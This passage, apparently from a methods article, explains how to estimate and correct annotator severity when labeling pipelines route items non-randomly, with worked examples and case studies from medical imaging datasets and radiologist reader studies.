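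When few workers move between firms, the estimated firm effects are noisy. This noise makes firms appear to differ more than they do, as the teachers did in Jochmans and Weidner's data. It also leads the analysis to understate how far high-wage workers concentrate in high-paying firms. Economists call this limited mobility bias.

The second bias arises in labeling because the estimated quality of an item with one label is the score plus the rater's estimated severity. If the analysis overestimates a rater's severity by 0.3 points, it also overestimates the quality of all that rater's single-label items by 0.3 points. These errors make it look as if strict raters get better items.

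Suppose the true severities and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors then add 0.09 to the estimated covariance between severity and quality. If the pipeline sends worse items to stricter raters, so that the true covariance is −0.09, the estimate will be zero on average, and an auditor would conclude that the pipeline doesn't route by quality.

More data of the same kind may not help, because the bias can remain substantial even with very large numbers of workers and firms, according to Bonhomme and colleagues. They recommend deleting a growing share of the job movers at random and checking whether the result changes. In German data, the correlation between worker and firm effects was low or negative with 10% of the workers and positive and quite large with all of them. The kind of firms stayed the same, so the change in correlation suggests noise.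 A labeling team could run the same check by deleting a growing share of its second labels at random. If the estimated spread of severity grows as more labels are deleted, the estimate from the full data is probably too large.

Comparisons between groups are safer because errors for individual firms tend to average out. The same should hold when comparing specialists with crowd workers, as long as many raters link the two tiers. If only one person links them, an error in that person's estimated severity shifts the estimates for the whole tier.

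A correction based on weak links can also make the scores worse. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.5, the correction replaces a typical error of 0.3 points from severity with one of 0.5 points from estimation. An analyst can reduce the typical error to 0.26 points by first multiplying each estimated severity by 0.26, the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences in severity. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) develops estimators of this kind, called shrinkage estimators, which accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

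*Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) describes the drawback of one such method: it pulls every effect toward the overall average. This bias matters more in a routed pipeline because it hides part of any real gap between specialists and crowd workers, much as a single prior for all items does. Using a separate average for each tier again helps only if there are enough links to estimate it.

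Long chains can also give wrong comparisons when a rater in the middle is harsher on some items than on others, and adding more items doesn't fix this. *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* (2026) shows that the estimated difference between two firms generally depends on workers who moved through other firms. Suppose raters A and B give the same scores on the easy items they share, and B and C give the same scores on the hard items they share. The chain implies that A and C are equally strict. But if B is half a point harsher on hard items than on easy ones, and A and C each apply one standard to all items, C is half a point harsher than A.

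The connectedness measure λ₂ can help a team compare designs before it pays for labels. λ₂ was only 0.0039 for the North Carolina teachers, but Jochmans and Weidner found 0.33 for a network of 365 British occupations linked by workers who moved between them. It is about 0.05 for the ring of 20 raters and about 1.05 for evenly spread pairs. Doubling the number of items in every link of the ring would reduce the noise but not change λ₂.

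### Experiments with linking sets

*Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000) tested a linking set in a real scoring session of the Test of Spoken English. Because pairs of raters had scored very few speakers in common, all the raters also scored six benchmark tapes. The study compared analyses that used different subsets of these tapes.

Every subset was enough to put all the raters and speakers on one scale, but tapes of the best speakers gave the most stable links and tapes of the weakest speakers the least stable. Tapes on which a speaker's performance varied from question to question were harder to score but tended to link raters better than tapes of consistent speakers. This result is a reason not to build test sets from items with obvious answers, as teams often do. An item that nearly everyone approves gives little information about who is strict. Under the Rasch model, an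 approval rate of 95% gives about a fifth as much information about severity as a rate of 50%.

In some studies, the size of the linking set had surprisingly little effect on the estimates. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated large, sparse assessment networks and varied the linking set's size, its quality level and how well its ratings fitted the model. The estimates for the people being rated and for the tasks hardly changed. The estimates for raters were also quite robust but more sensitive to a smaller linking set. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022) summarizes that work and reports correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between estimates based on three, six and eight linking performances.

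Yeates and colleagues got less reassuring results from a real examination, in which each of 113 medical students met examiners from only one of eight groups. To link the groups, the researchers filmed a few students and asked each examiner to score four videos of the task that examiner had examined. About three quarters of the examiners took part. The researchers then deleted some of the video scores and recalculated how much to raise or lower each student's result.

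| Videos per examiner | Median correlation with the adjustments from four videos | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.91 |

These correlations are inflated because each smaller set of videos is part of the full set it is compared with. In a stricter test, which compared pairs of videos with none in common, the adjustments correlated at only 0.41, 0.58 and 0.62, so a student's adjustment depended heavily on which two videos the examiners had scored. When Yeates and colleagues kept the video scores of only half of all examiners, the correlation with the original adjustments ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, depending on which examiners were left.

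In the conference paper *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) compared ways of arranging the overlap and found only small differences. When most people got only one rating, standard errors were smallest if all raters scored the same linking set. When everyone got two ratings, standard errors were slightly smaller if each rater shared many people with two other raters than if each shared one person with many raters. This second result is the reverse of the one in the budget table, where evenly spread pairs beat the ring, possibly because standard errors calculated for one rater at a time can miss the noise that builds up along a chain.

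A linking set also doesn't guarantee that correcting for severity will help. Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, started from a crossed dataset in which three raters had scored metaphors by 132 people. They kept all the ratings for 20 randomly chosen people and one rater's scores for each of the others. Corrected and uncorrected scores from this reduced dataset both correlated at 0.74 with the corrected scores from the full one. When they kept two of the three raters for everyone, the correction raised the correlation from 0.90 to 0.93.

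*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* examines how many raters and tasks two tests must share to be linked when different people take them. In labeling terms, the people might be chatbots, the tasks prompts, and the tests this year's and last year's evaluations. The study simulated a new test whose takers were half a logit weaker on average, fixed the shared raters and tasks at their known values, and estimated everything else. A link counted as good enough if the error was about as small as when both groups had the same ability distribution and no link was needed.

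| People | Tasks | Raters | Raters per performance | Shared raters plus shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 12 |

The last row means, for example, nine of the 20 raters and three of the five tasks. Linacre's rule of thumb of five raters and five tasks would be more than enough for the smaller tests but not enough for the largest.

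Some of these experiments don't include the confounding that routing creates. The linking simulation assigned performances to the groups of raters in turn, and Primi and colleagues also rotated the raters, so a performance's quality or difficulty did not affect who rated it. Wind and Jones varied the linking set but not the basis for assigning the rest of the work.

Rotation makes linking easier, at least for methods that assume a distribution of quality. If each of our 20 raters got 500 random items, we could estimate the difference in severity between two raters from their averages alone, with a standard error of 0.09, which is smaller than the linking set of 50 gives. In a routed pipeline those averages are misleading, and only the shared items can be used to compare severity. The numbers in the table are therefore minimums for a pipeline that sends hard items to particular raters.

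### Which items to share

A linking set should include some items of every type that the pipeline routes differently. Suppose all 50 shared items are easy. If specialists and crowd workers agree about easy answers but specialists are a point stricter about hard ones, the linking set will show no difference between the two groups.

With 25 easy and 25 hard items, the team can estimate how much the gap between two raters changes from one type to the other. The standard error is 0.4 points, twice that of the gap itself. With 45 easy items and five hard ones, it rises to 0.67. The set would need 200 items and 3,800 extra labels to measure this interaction for individual raters as precisely as the 50 items measure severity. Fifty items can be enough for whole tiers. If four specialists and 16 crowd workers all label 25 items of each type, the standard error of the interaction between tier and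 type is about 0.16, counting only the noise in individual ratings. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* describes designs with one or two ratings per performance as a challenge for detecting rater biases of this kind.

The range of quality among the shared items may matter less than the range of item types. *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* (Wind and Jones, 2018), a study of teacher evaluations, found that estimates didn't systematically lose precision when the shared ratings covered a different range from the ordinary ones. But precise estimates can still miss an interaction between annotator and item type.

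Within each type, the team should draw the items at random. If a coordinator picks hard items that seem suitable for crowd workers, the set will measure how crowd workers handle only the easiest hard items. Mixing the shared items into the normal workload without marking them also helps, since raters may take more care when they know someone is checking. An AI judge that labels every item could provide another link between raters.

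### Weighting labels by the chance of assignment

A linking set depends on a model of how annotator severity and item quality combine. A team that controls the router can avoid that model by assigning items partly at random and recording the assignment probabilities. Hospitals sometimes approximate this unintentionally when the next scan goes to whoever is on duty.

Let p(i, r) be the probability that item i goes to rater r. To estimate the average score that r would have given to all N items, we divide each score r gave by its probability, add up the results and divide by N:

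average for r = (1/N) × Σ y(i, r) / p(i, r).

In inverse-probability weighting, an item that had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the rater counts ten times, because on average it represents ten such items, nine of which went elsewhere.

To see it work, take raters A and B from the earlier example, with 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard items. A would average 6.0 on the easy items and 4.5 on the hard ones, and B half a point less on each. The router sends each easy item to A with probability 0.9 and each hard item to B with probability 0.9. Leaving noise aside, A gets 4,500 easy and 500 hard items, and B gets the reverse. Their raw averages are 5.85 and 4.15, a gap of 1.70. The weighted averages are

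A: (4,500 × 6.0 / 0.9 + 500 × 4.5 / 0.1) / 10,000 = 5.25
B: (500 × 5.5 / 0.1 + 4,500 × 4.0 / 0.9) / 10,000 = 4.75

The gap is now 0.5, although no item has two labels. The method would also work if B were harsher only on hard items, because it doesn't assume that severity is constant. It estimates only averages, so we can't use it to find the label A would have given to a particular item of B's.

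The method fails when some probabilities are very small. The next table shows what happens to A's average on the 5,000 hard items as the router becomes stricter, assuming that quality differences and noise together give the scores on these items a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

| Chance that a hard item goes to A | Weight of each | Hard items A can expect | Standard error of A's average on them |
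|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.5 | Usually no items |
| 0 | Undefined | 0 | No estimate possible |

In the fourth row, A has a 61% chance of getting no hard items, in which case the formula gives an overall average of about 3.0. If A gets one hard item and scores it 4.5, the formula gives about 7.5, which is above the top of the seven-point scale. Over many repetitions of the project, the results would average out to the right answer, 5.25, but a team runs the project only once. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent such extreme estimates, but this brings back some of the confounding. With a probability of 0.01 and a cap of 10, A's average would be about 5.86, close to the raw one, even after dividing by the sum of the weights.

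A team can keep the probabilities away from zero by assigning a share of items at random. If 10% of the items go to one of 20 raters at random, every item has at least a 0.5% chance of reaching each rater. The largest possible weight is then 200, and each rater gets about 50 random items, as in the budget. The team has to log the probability when it assigns the item, because later updates to the router can change the probabilities. The team also has to record skips, because if a rater can decline an assigned item, the logged probability is no longer the probability that the rater labels it.

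*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen et al., 2023) applied this method to scientific conferences, which route papers to reviewers by expertise. Some conferences had added randomness to stop groups of reviewers from arranging to review one another's papers. AAAI, a large AI conference, capped the chance of any particular reviewer getting any particular paper at 52% when it matched 8,450 papers with 3,145 reviewers. This randomness let the researchers estimate how expert reviewers would have felt under other assignment rules. They weighted each review by the probability of its assignment under the new rule divided by the probability under the old one.

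At a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and a reviewer's own work raised reviewers' self-reported expertise. Randomizing the assignments lowered it only slightly at the two venues that Saveski and colleagues studied. This suggests that a labeling team could randomize some assignments without losing much quality, but self-reported expertise is a weak measure of review quality. Capping the largest assignment probabilities doesn't raise all the small ones above zero. Many of the assignments that the researchers wanted to evaluate had zero probability under the rule in use, so there were no reviews from them to weight.

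### Bounds for ratings that could never happen

When an assignment probability is zero, we can still calculate the lowest and highest possible answers by filling in every missing score with the lowest value on the scale and then with the highest. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

In the original example, A gets only easy items (average 6.0) and B only hard ones (average 4.0). A's missing average on hard items could be anything from 1 to 7, so A's average over all the items lies between 3.5 and 6.5. B's lies between 2.5 and 5.5. B could therefore be up to 4 points harsher than A or up to 2 points more generous. These bounds are valid but so wide that they are nearly useless. At AAAI, Saveski and colleagues also found the Manski bounds uninformative for some of the rules they compared.

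They narrowed the bounds with two weaker kinds of assumption. Monotonicity says that a better match between reviewer and paper never gives a worse review. In the data, about three quarters of the comparable pairs of reviews at AAAI fitted this assumption. Smoothness says that similar matches give reviews of similar quality. Applied one after the other to A and B, assumptions like these have the following effect:

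| Assumption | How much harsher B is than A, over all items |
|---|---|
| All scores lie between 1 and 7 | −2 to 4 |
| Also, neither rater scores hard items higher than easy ones on average | −2 to 2 |
| Also, neither rater's two averages differ by more than 2 points | 0 to 2 |

The last row rules out B being the more generous rater only because it assumes a limit of 2 points, which the team can't confirm from the labels. With a limit of 3 points, the range would be −1 to 2, and B could be more generous. If the router sent 50 randomly chosen hard items to A, the team could estimate A's missing average with a standard error of about 0.2 instead of guessing it.

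## Medical images: who labeled what, and what it did to the labels

Many developers train diagnostic software on X-rays and scans labeled by physicians or medical students. Papers on these datasets often describe how the team divided the labeling, so we can see how routing works in practice and how it affects the labels.

### Blocks, tiers and specialties

In *PatchChestCT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided three-dimensional chest CT scans from a hospital in Istanbul among medical students by case number. Each student chose scans from a separate range, such as 1 to 5,000, and marked where they showed any of nine abnormalities, such as a collapsed part of the lung. The instructions encouraged students to prefer scans with visible abnormalities and otherwise to choose at random. The finished dataset covers 2,201 of about 25,700 scans.

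The case number therefore determined which student might see a scan, and that student's judgment helped determine whether the scan entered the dataset. A student who notices faint abnormalities will pick different scans from one who notices only obvious ones. If one block of cases has more hernias marked than another, either the patients or the students could be the reason. The published folder names include the case number, but the files as the team describes them don't identify the student. Publishing each student's range of case numbers would be enough to show who first labeled each scan.

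A senior physician reviewed every annotation. If something looked wrong, two more annotators labeled the scan again, and the physician decided between them if they disagreed. To measure agreement, the team had two other annotators label 100 random scans without seeing the existing labels. They nearly always agreed on whether an abnormality was present, but their marks overlapped much less, with an average Dice score of 0.48. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two marked areas, so 1 means a perfect match. When the physician corrected the 185 validation scans, the original and corrected marks had a Dice score of 0.89, but the physician started from the existing marks and may have left many alone because they looked acceptable. The 100 random scans could have served as a linking set between students, but the team reports only the overall agreement.

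Other projects divide the work by experience. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (Multusch, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) used a crossed design to compare the tiers. Five medical students, five junior radiologists and five senior ones outlined the same structures on the same 53 chest X-rays, and the team checked their outlines against a consensus of three senior radiologists. For the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes, students had an average Dice score of 0.52 and seniors 0.63. The tiers differed far less on the heart and lungs.

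Multusch and colleagues recommend mixing the tiers so that experts can concentrate on difficult structures. A project that followed this advice strictly could no longer compare the tiers on the same structures, which is the comparison that justified the advice. Students would outline lungs and seniors would outline pneumonia, so the students would probably have the higher average score because lungs are easier. Experience also only roughly predicted how well an individual rater did. One junior radiologist didn't follow the instructions for lungs and did far worse than the others, and the most experienced rater was only average on most structures. Neither fact would show up in a dataset that records the tier but not the person.

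### Adjudication

Medical teams often settle disagreements between raters by adjudication, a form of escalation. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026) used adjudication when testing a commercial diagnostic system on 21,581 X-rays from 20 countries. AZmed, which employs some of the paper's authors, makes the system. Two raters examined each X-ray, and a third radiologist settled any disagreement about a finding. The first two disagreed 4.74% of the time, or on about 1,020 X-rays if the rate is per X-ray.

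Adjudication sends hard cases to one person by design. Suppose 10% of the X-rays are hard. Every radiologist, including the adjudicator, is right on 99% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, and they make mistakes independently. For a yes-or-no finding, the first two raters disagree on about 5% of the X-rays, close to the rate in the study. Hard X-rays make up 64% of these disagreements. The adjudicator is right on 87% of the disputed X-rays, while each of the first two raters is right on 97% of all the X-rays, even though all three are equally good.

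Measuring how often the adjudicator agrees with the first raters doesn't help either. On a yes-or-no finding, the adjudicator must agree with one rater and disagree with the other, so the agreement rate is exactly 50% whoever the adjudicator is. The adjudicator also never reviews the findings that both first raters get wrong. In the example, these account for almost two fifths of the errors left in the final labels, and the share would be larger if the raters tended to make the same mistakes.

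The study also routed X-rays by specialty. Chest specialists labeled only chest X-rays. Bone and joint specialists labeled the rest, together with radiographers, who are trained to take X-rays. Differences between the two groups of labelers are therefore confounded with differences between chest and bone X-rays.

Adjudication can change the standard behind the labels too. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two groups of radiologists label the same 1,100 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the team picked a panel of three radiologists at random from each group. The members of each panel labeled the X-ray alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. Because the two groups never communicated, the team could check whether a second panel would reach the same conclusion. The table shows agreement on a scale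 where 1 is perfect and 0 means the labels are completely unreliable.

| Finding | Two individuals | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

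For most findings, the improvement came from having three radiologists instead of one, and discussion added little. Discussion helped most with fractures and fluid in the lungs. It also changed the number of X-rays labeled positive, which in one group fell by 6% for fluid in the lungs and rose by 8% to 66% for the other findings. When radiologists disagreed about a fracture, they almost always ended up agreeing that there was one, because those who hadn't reported it had overlooked it.

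Disputed X-rays are therefore labeled by a different standard from undisputed ones. A faint fracture becomes positive if one of the three radiologists spots it, but an equally faint one stays negative if all three miss it. An analyst who compared the labels from before and after discussion might conclude that the panels had become more willing to call something a fracture, when the labels had changed mostly because the radiologists looked at the images again.

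### Seventeen radiologists and 15,000 chest X-rays

Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) recruited 17 radiologists, all with at least eight years of experience, to label *VinDr-CXR*, a set of 18,000 chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three of them labeled each of the 15,000 training X-rays without seeing one another's work, either drawing boxes around abnormalities or choosing "no finding". The release includes a rater ID with each of these labels. For the 3,000 test X-rays, two more experienced radiologists then reviewed the three sets of labels and agreed on a final version, which has no rater IDs.

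The rater IDs show that the work was divided very unevenly. *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same three radiologists, R8, R9 and R10, labeled 3,315 of the 3,516 abnormal training X-rays, or 94%. Nguyen and colleagues count 4,394 abnormal X-rays in the training set, and neither paper explains the difference. Even if R8 to R10 labeled none of the extra X-rays, their share would still be 75%.

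Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023), in *Prevention Is Better Than Cure*, divided the 17 radiologists into three groups and measured how often all three radiologists who labeled an X-ray agreed on every type of abnormality. A radiologist on the team also re-examined ten random "no finding" X-rays from each of the 17 and counted how many did show a finding.

| Radiologists | What they labeled | Full agreement | Wrong "no finding" labels |
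|---|---|---|---|
| R1 to R7 | X-rays on which they marked almost nothing | 100% | 9 of 70 |
| R8 to R10 | X-rays with 95% of all the marked abnormalities | 46% | 5 of 30 |
| R11 to R17 | Mostly X-rays with no finding | 94% | 18 of 70 |

A manager couldn't tell from the agreement rates alone whether R8 to R10 were careless, because agreeing about a healthy chest takes one decision, while agreeing about a diseased one can take several. Suppose an X-ray shows three borderline abnormalities, and each radiologist has an 80% chance of marking each one. All three radiologists will make the same choice about any one abnormality 52% of the time, and about all three abnormalities only 14% of the time.

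Identical radiologists could produce agreement rates this far apart. Suppose that any three of the 17 would fully agree on 98% of normal X-rays and 5% of abnormal ones. They would then fully agree on 47% of a set of X-rays that is 55% abnormal, and on 93% of a set that is 5% abnormal. The 55% is realistic for R8 to R10, who each labeled somewhat more than 6,000 X-rays.

Unclear rules made abnormal X-rays even harder to agree on. The radiologist on Hryniewska's team noticed that some raters marked an enlarged aorta in older patients, while others accepted it as normal for the patient's age. The definitions also overlapped: "lung opacity" covered six of the other types of abnormality. R8 to R10 faced nearly all of these ambiguities because they had nearly all of the abnormal X-rays.

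We can compare R8, R9 and R10 because they labeled the same X-rays. Le and colleagues trained a separate detection program on each one's labels and tested it against the consensus labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the programs scored 0.121, 0.132 and 0.124, so none of the three looks much worse than the others. A program trained on all their labels together scored 0.148. We can't use these results to compare the three with the other 14.

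### Was it the radiologists or the X-rays?

The strongest evidence that the groups had different X-rays comes from missing patient data. Each image file has fields for the patient's age and sex, and the radiologists who labeled the images didn't enter this data. For R1 to R7, most files have no age, and the sex is either missing or "other". For R11 to R17, most files give the sex. If the team had assigned X-rays at random from the whole collection, every group would have had nearly the same share of missing data. The groups must have received X-rays from different sources, perhaps different hospitals or batches.

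Nguyen and colleagues write that they shuffled the images before assigning them, and mention no routing rule. They may have shuffled within batches and given different batches to different groups. That would have kept radiologists from guessing who else had a given X-ray, which was the purpose of the shuffling, but the groups would have had different caseloads.

Different caseloads don't rule out differences between the radiologists. In the re-check, the error rates on "no finding" labels were 13% for R1 to R7, 17% for R8 to R10 and 26% for R11 to R17. With so few X-rays, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 7–23%, 7–34% and 17–37%). The re-check provides no evidence that R8 to R10 overlook more than the others.

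The re-check also puts R8 to R10 at a disadvantage, because a "no finding" label is more likely to be wrong when disease is common. Suppose every radiologist misses 10% of abnormal X-rays and never labels a normal one abnormal. If 55% of the X-rays are abnormal, 11% of the "no finding" labels will be wrong, compared with only 0.5% if 5% are abnormal.

R1 to R7 are harder to explain. If about 13% of their "no finding" X-rays showed an abnormality, they should have marked plenty of abnormalities, but R2 marked three and the others none. A healthy caseload can't explain this by itself. Perhaps someone had removed the X-rays with clear abnormalities, leaving only ones that are easy to overlook. R1 to R7 may also have ignored findings they considered unimportant, or the radiologist who re-checked the X-rays may have been unusually strict. With ten X-rays per person and a single checker, we can't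 tell which.

Hryniewska and colleagues describe R8 to R10 as working on their own part of the dataset and calculate agreement within each group, which suggests that the groups had few or no X-rays in common. If so, a severity or accuracy model could compare radiologists within a group but not across groups. Having all 17 radiologists label the same 200 random X-rays would have allowed comparisons across groups. This would have taken 2,800 more labels, adding about 6% to the 45,000 in the training set. Hryniewska and colleagues recommend assigning radiologists to images at random.

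### What networks learn from the labels

A network trained on one person's labels also learns that person's habits. Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, using 21 brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages small areas of the brain, called lesions. Two raters had outlined the lesions on every scan, so the differences between their labels couldn't come from having different scans. Rater 1 had four years of experience at this task and rater 2 had ten. The team trained the same kind of network on each rater's outlines, then compared each network's outlines of other scans with both raters' outlines of them.

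| Dice score of a network trained on | Compared with rater 1 | Compared with rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's outlines | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2's outlines | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The two raters' own outlines had a Dice score of 0.73 with each other, so each network matched its own rater better than the raters matched each other. The networks also made the difference between the raters more consistent. Rater 1 marked a smaller total lesion volume than rater 2 on 15 of the 21 scans, but the network trained on rater 1 marked a smaller volume than the other network on 20. One likely reason is that a rater's random slips change from scan to scan and largely average out in training, while a habit of drawing lesions too small doesn't. Physicians use the total volume to judge how severe the disease is, so such a habit could affect their assessments.

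Routing could make the problem harder to detect. If rater 1 had labeled only scans from one hospital and rater 2 only scans from another, a network trained on all the scans could learn to draw smaller lesions on scans that look like the first hospital's. Doing so would raise its score on held-out scans that were routed the same way.

In *Rethinking Generalization*, Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022) studied data that come close to this situation: scans from six clinical trials of multiple sclerosis, with 390 patients from each. Each scan had only one set of outlines, which trained experts made by correcting a program's output. The trials ran at different times and may have used different versions of the program. The researchers compared networks trained on one trial, a network trained on all six, and a third kind that was also given the name of the trial. In the table, RRMS, SPMS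 and PPMS are three forms of the disease.

| Dice score on new scans from | Trained on that trial only | Trained on all six | Trained on all six and told the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
| RRMS-B | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| SPMS-A | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| SPMS-B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| PPMS-A | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| PPMS-B | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

The network that wasn't given each scan's trial did worse in five of the six cases, despite having six times as much data. Adding that information more than made up the loss. The third network has a few parameters for each trial that scale and shift its internal signals, and it shares all its other parameters across trials, so it can outline any scan in the style of any trial.

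The trials differed in both their patients and their labels, but there is good evidence that the labels were the main cause of these results. A network trained on SPMS-A scored 0.785 on RRMS-B, where the patients had a different form of the disease, and only 0.679 on SPMS-B, where they had the same form. The trials also grouped more by version of the labeling process than by form of the disease. However, the numbers for each trial can also absorb any other difference between trials. The effects of individual raters are unknown because some raters worked on several trials and no scan had two sets of outlines.

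A newer model estimates each rater's habits directly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process with Explicit Modelling*, had three researchers outline the prostate on 6,644 ultrasound images, and a clinician refined their majority vote into a reference. In the model, rater r includes a pixel with probability

Φ((τ + μ(r)) / √(1 + η² + σ²(r))),

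where Φ turns a score into a probability using the bell curve. The score τ and its uncertainty η² come from the image. The rater's bias μ(r) works like severity with the sign reversed, and σ²(r) measures the rater's inconsistency. For a pixel with τ = 0 and no uncertainty, the estimated values give the three raters a 60%, 23% and 72% chance of including it.

When the team varied raters' bias and inconsistency in a simulation, bias damaged the predicted probabilities much more. The model could separate each rater's bias from the effect of the image because every rater outlined every image.

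### X-rays that went to whoever was on call

Emergency departments in the US Veterans Health Administration come much closer to random assignment, because a chest X-ray there usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, collected 5.5 million of these X-rays and analyzed 4,663,840, read by 3,199 radiologists. Each X-ray had only one radiologist, so they couldn't compare radiologists on shared items. They instead assumed that, at the same location and time, no radiologist gets sicker patients than another.

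To check this, Chan and colleagues took 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, such as age, temperature and earlier illnesses. They tested how well these predicted whether the patient received a pneumonia diagnosis and how often the assigned radiologist diagnosed pneumonia in other patients. The F-statistic, which is close to 1 when the characteristics predict nothing, was 608.20 for the patient's diagnosis and 2.28 for the radiologist's tendency. VinDr-CXR would fail a check like this, because a missing age alone makes some groups of radiologists much more likely than others to have labeled the image.

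An F-statistic of 2.28 is small but still more than chance would produce in so large a sample. Chan and colleagues learned of two possible reasons. Some locations had radiologists who read chest X-rays only when the regular readers were unavailable, and some had several sites, each with its own patients and staff. Because the data recorded neither, the researchers repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 locations, where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists. The F-statistic there was 1.40, which still indicates a slight imbalance.

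Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%. A miss means that a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. The treating physician also contributes to the diagnosis, so these figures measure the radiologist's influence on a joint decision.

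### Different cut-offs or different skill

A radiologist may diagnose pneumonia more often than colleagues do because they use a lower cut-off for calling an X-ray positive, or because they are less skilled at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In a 2016 study of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues reported that specialists often disagreed about whether the blood vessels in an image were abnormal enough for a diagnosis. The pattern of their disagreements suggested that they ranked the images similarly but used different cut-offs.

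Suppose two specialists, A and B, rank ten eyes in the same order, from 1 (healthiest) to 10 (most diseased). A diagnoses disease from eye 6 upward and B from eye 8 upward, so they disagree only about eyes 6 and 7. If a project sends eyes 1 to 7 to A and eyes 8 to 10 to B, and has both specialists label only eyes 1, 2, 9 and 10, they will agree on every shared eye and the project won't detect their different cut-offs. To detect them, it has to have both specialists label some borderline eyes. Asking which of two eyes looks worse would avoid the problem, because A and B would give the same answer for every pair.

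Different cut-offs alone can't explain the veterans' data. If all radiologists ranked X-rays the same way, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues found that they missed more, with about 0.29 additional misses for each additional diagnosis, and 0.34 in the 44 balanced locations. Sicker patients can't explain much of this, because the number of misses expected from patients' characteristics rose by only 0.10 per additional diagnosis overall and 0.02 in the balanced locations. Radiologists who diagnosed more must therefore have been less skilled on average.

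To find out how much skill mattered, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia if the signal is above a cut-off. The signal's correlation with the true condition was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 for one at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With these priorities, a radiologist who is less sure has good reason to diagnose pneumonia in more patients.

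In the model, giving every radiologist the same skill reduces the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them the same priorities instead reduces the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and has no significant effect on misses. These percentages depend on the model's assumption that signals follow a bell curve, but the evidence that radiologists differ in skill does not.

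Correcting labels for severity alone may not improve them. This correction assumes that a high diagnosis rate comes from the radiologist's cut-off, and tries to move everyone to the same one. Chan and colleagues simulated a single cut-off for all radiologists and found no benefit; the estimated effect was slightly negative. Combining the signals of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current and perfect diagnosis, assuming that their errors were independent.

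### Split-plot reader studies

Researchers testing whether an AI tool helps radiologists can choose which radiologist reads which case. In a fully crossed study, every radiologist reads every case both with and without the tool. In a split-plot study, the researchers randomly divide the radiologists and the cases into blocks, and each radiologist reads only the cases in their own block, also with and without the tool. With 12 radiologists and 240 cases, a fully crossed study takes 2,880 readings with the tool and 2,880 without it. A split-plot study with four blocks, each with three radiologists and 60 cases, takes 720 with the tool and 720 without it.

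The blocks have no cases or radiologists in common, so this is a nested design, but it can still measure the tool's effect. Suppose the tool adds t to a score. In the additive model, the difference between a radiologist's two scores on a case is, apart from noise,

(q − s + t) − (q − s) = t.

The quality of the case and the severity of the radiologist both cancel.

All 12 radiologists could instead read the same 60 cases, which would also take 720 readings of each kind. The split-plot study covers four times as many cases, so it is more precise if the tool helps more on some cases than on others. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across cases, this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.13 points with 60 cases and 0.06 with 240.

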